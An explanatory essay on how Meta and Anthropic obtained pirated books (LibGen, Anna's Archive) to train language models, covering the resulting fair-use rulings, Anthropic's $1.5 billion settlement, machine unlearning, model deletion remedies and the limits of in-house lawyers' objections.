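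Meta downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether its books were useful, intending to license them if they were. In spring 2023, after licensing talks failed and staff took the matter to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies. Neither side disputes this account. The authors' lawyers also cite an internal memo, quoted in Locus' *AI News* (2025), recording that the team was "approved to use LibGen" after "escalation to MZ".

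Mora reports in *New Meta Emails Reveal That the Company Downloaded 81.7 TB* that one Meta employee, Melanie Kambadur, refused in October 2022 to take part in this kind of data collection. In April 2023 the research engineer Nikolay Bashlykov wrote that torrenting "from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". Torrenting software downloads a file in pieces from many other users and usually uploads pieces to them at the same time. In September, according to a press report quoted by beSpacific, Bashlykov warned Meta's legal team that torrenting the books meant sharing them with outsiders, which "could be legally not OK".

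These messages show that staff saw a legal risk. The authors also allege that Meta knew it was breaking the law, but no court has found that.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on Meta's training two days after Alsup's decision in the Anthropic case. Meta won, but Chhabria said this was only because the thirteen authors suing it had "made the wrong arguments". He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in most cases, because a model can flood the market with competing books. The authors had presented no evidence that this would harm sales of their books.

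The case continues over Meta's uploading. Meta considers any uploading part of the same fair use, since torrent users upload to one another by design (Van der Sar, *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*). The two sides still dispute how much Meta uploaded and whether it included these authors' books. In October 2026, a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who had approved the downloads or the torrenting (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen*, 2026). The authors have also asked permission to appeal the ruling on training. Later in October, Chhabria took over three more authors' lawsuits against Meta.

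### What an earlier objection might have changed

Someone at Anthropic could have proposed buying and scanning printed books in January 2021, three years before the company did so. Legal doubts that arose in between made Anthropic less willing to train on pirated books, but it did not delete them. Deleting them would have removed Judge Alsup's main reason for ruling against the company, but it would not have undone the original download. Alsup also wrote that buying a book later would not excuse having stolen it. The best time to object was therefore before the download, months or years before any training run.

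Meta is a harder case, because its lawyers were already involved. PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026) summarises testimony from James Beldock, whom Meta chose to speak for it on torrenting. Beldock said lawyers helped review datasets for approval. Meta had no policy on torrenting until 2025, and knew that the leaders of its research group had approved the use of LibGen but not which individuals had done so. If lawyers warned against using LibGen, Meta overruled them. They may equally have advised that fair use would protect the company, and on training that advice would so far have been right.

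Bashlykov's warning was narrower and proved more useful. It concerned uploading, the issue Meta is still in court over. A Meta engineer wrote a program to stop the company's computers from sharing complete files, but it apparently wasn't designed to stop them from sharing pieces of files during a download. Beldock testified that the engineers running the torrents did not understand the upload settings. Meta torrented another collection, Anna's Archive, in early 2024, after the warning.

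A lawyer could have answered Bashlykov by asking for a test of those settings before the next download. The lawyer could also have asked engineers to download files directly from a website where possible, as Bashlykov did with about seven million LibGen files in 2023. Meta says torrenting was the only way to get Anna's Archive in bulk, so that collection might have had to wait. Either request would have delayed a download without ending the project.

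### The cost of lawful books

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's settlement | $1.5 billion |
| The same works at the usual legal minimum of $750 each | $362 million |
| The same works at the legal maximum of $150,000 each | $72 billion |
| Licences that Meta considered buying | Up to $100 million |
| Printed books that Anthropic bought | "Many millions of dollars" for millions of books |

Even divided among all seven million pirated copies, the settlement comes to $214 a copy, far more than a second-hand book usually costs. After pirating the copies, Anthropic bought millions of books, including every book at issue in the lawsuit. On these figures alone, a lawyer who had persuaded the founders to buy the books from the start would have saved them more than a billion dollars.

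Licences are harder to compare because Meta never learned how many books $100 million would license, and negotiating with thousands of authors might have taken years. But Claims Journal's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement for AI Downloads* (2025) reports that OpenAI and others had signed multimillion-dollar deals with major publishers, partly to avoid lawsuits.

A company has to weigh these costs against the time it gained. Anthropic had its first books three years before it hired Turvey, when, as a new company, it may not have had many millions of dollars to spend on printed books. Yet it told the court that it did not train any commercially released model on text from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror. If so, the files behind the settlement helped its products only indirectly, if at all, because Anthropic trained other models on parts of them and learned how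 much books improve a model. Its statement does not cover Books3.

Meta may have gained more, since it did train its released Llama models on pirated books. It has forecast revenue of $460 billion to $1.4 trillion from generative AI over ten years. Losing 1% of the lower figure while waiting for lawful books would have cost Meta $4.6 billion in revenue, three times Anthropic's settlement. The forecast is Meta's own, and revenue is not profit, but a company with such expectations might choose piracy again even if it knew it would have to settle. A lawyer who objects only that the plan could be expensive may therefore lose the argument.

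The law was also very uncertain. When Anthropic downloaded its first books, no American court had decided whether training a language model on copyrighted books was fair use. Two judges in the same federal district ruled in June 2025, and they disagreed about which act was the problem. One of them, Judge Chhabria, reasoned that because training was a new kind of use, downloading books for training was too (passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta*, 2025).

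Under Alsup's reasoning, therefore, objectors were right about the use of pirate websites but wrong about training on unlicensed books. Under Chhabria's, they would usually be right about the training, while their objection to the pirate websites was much weaker. Buying paper copies protected a company from Alsup's complaint but not from Chhabria's, which only a licence could fully answer.

A lawyer at the data stage can know all the facts and still have to guess how a judge will apply the law. This makes a veto over all training on books hard to justify. A veto over one source is much easier to defend when the company can buy the same books elsewhere, because if the lawyer's objection proves wrong, the company has lost only the price of the books and some time.

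### Removing a book from a trained model

Deleting a pirated file does not change a model already trained on it. During training, each passage slightly changes many of the model's parameters, and every later change builds on the earlier ones. No identifiable group of parameters contains a particular book, so the only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it.

Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, which usually train the finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain text. The experiments on dangerous biology showed how hard it is to prove that this training removes the information rather than hiding it.

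Companies can more easily stop a model from reciting a book. Meta trained its models not to reproduce copyrighted text, and experts who tried to get around that training could not obtain more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the thirteen authors' books. This defeated the claim that Llama could repeat their work, but training on the books still improved the model.

Courts have so far preferred money to deletion in these cases. Chhabria wrote that when a fair use defence fails, the company will often have to pay for a licence, and must stop only if it can't or won't pay. The authors suing Meta did not ask the court to make Meta retrain its existing models without their books. In the Anthropic case, one author asked for AI models to be deleted, but Martínez-Olguín replied that this went beyond the settlement.

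The US Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete models and algorithms in privacy cases. In 2021, the photo storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed using customers' pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. Both companies accepted these terms in settlements, and presumably lost much less than a developer would by deleting a large language model.

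Deletion is a stronger deterrent than a fine because it takes away the product along with the time the company saved. But it could be far out of proportion to the harm if a judge ordered a model destroyed because a small part of its training data was unlawful. It would also be largely ineffective for Llama, whose weights are already public.

Before training, a lawyer who cannot stop the use of a doubtful source can at least ask engineers to store it separately and record which models they train on it. Anthropic had a spreadsheet of the data it used for different models. If its statement to the court is correct, it had kept the two disputed collections out of its commercial models, so even an order to delete every model trained on them would not have affected its products.

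### The limits of company lawyers

Under the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, a company's lawyer who knows that an employee is breaking the law must normally take the matter to more senior managers, and if necessary to the board, when the violation is likely to cause the company substantial injury. Because the rule protects the company as the lawyer's client, it would not require a lawyer to report a plan that hurt authors but was unlikely to hurt the company.

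Their advice is also usually confidential. The *Kadrey letter re crime fraud exception* (2025), written by lawyers for the authors suing Meta, says that the memo about Zuckerberg's decision contains a section headed "Legal Risk", which Meta had blacked out. The authors argued that Meta had lost its right to secrecy by using its lawyers to commit a crime. Judge Chhabria read the documents in private and saw no evidence that Meta had used its lawyers in this way, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta win judge Chhabria rejects Kadrey book authors' assertion that Meta attorneys* (2025). The public still does not know whether Meta's lawyers warned against the plan.

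Meta argued that confidentiality exists so that companies can discuss difficult legal questions frankly. This is a strong argument because an engineer like Bashlykov may never ask for advice if opposing lawyers can read the question. But companies cannot always keep such discussions secret. After deleting datasets made from LibGen, OpenAI first said that it had not been using them, then claimed that its reasons for deleting them were confidential legal advice. Mondaq's *In re OpenAI Inc Copyright Infringement Litigation* reports that the court found OpenAI had waived its right to keep them secret. A Bloomberg Law article quoted by Currier (2025) explains that such messages could help prove wilful infringement, which raises the maximum damages to $150,000 per work. Cautious staff may decide not to put warnings in writing.

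Lawyers also look for liability, which can differ from harm. When Anthropic replaced pirated books with second-hand ones, it solved most of its legal problem, but authors earn nothing from used book sales. Meta trained its models not to recite text, which protected the company from one legal claim but did nothing about the competition from AI-written books that worried Chhabria.

The Anthropic settlement covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines. Registration lets owners claim the statutory damages that made the case so expensive for Anthropic. A lawyer who considered only financial risk would have worried much less about pirating unregistered books, although their authors had lost just as much.

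Authors would have raised different concerns if anyone had consulted them. All thirteen authors who sued Meta said they would be open to licensing their books for AI training, and that Meta had never asked.
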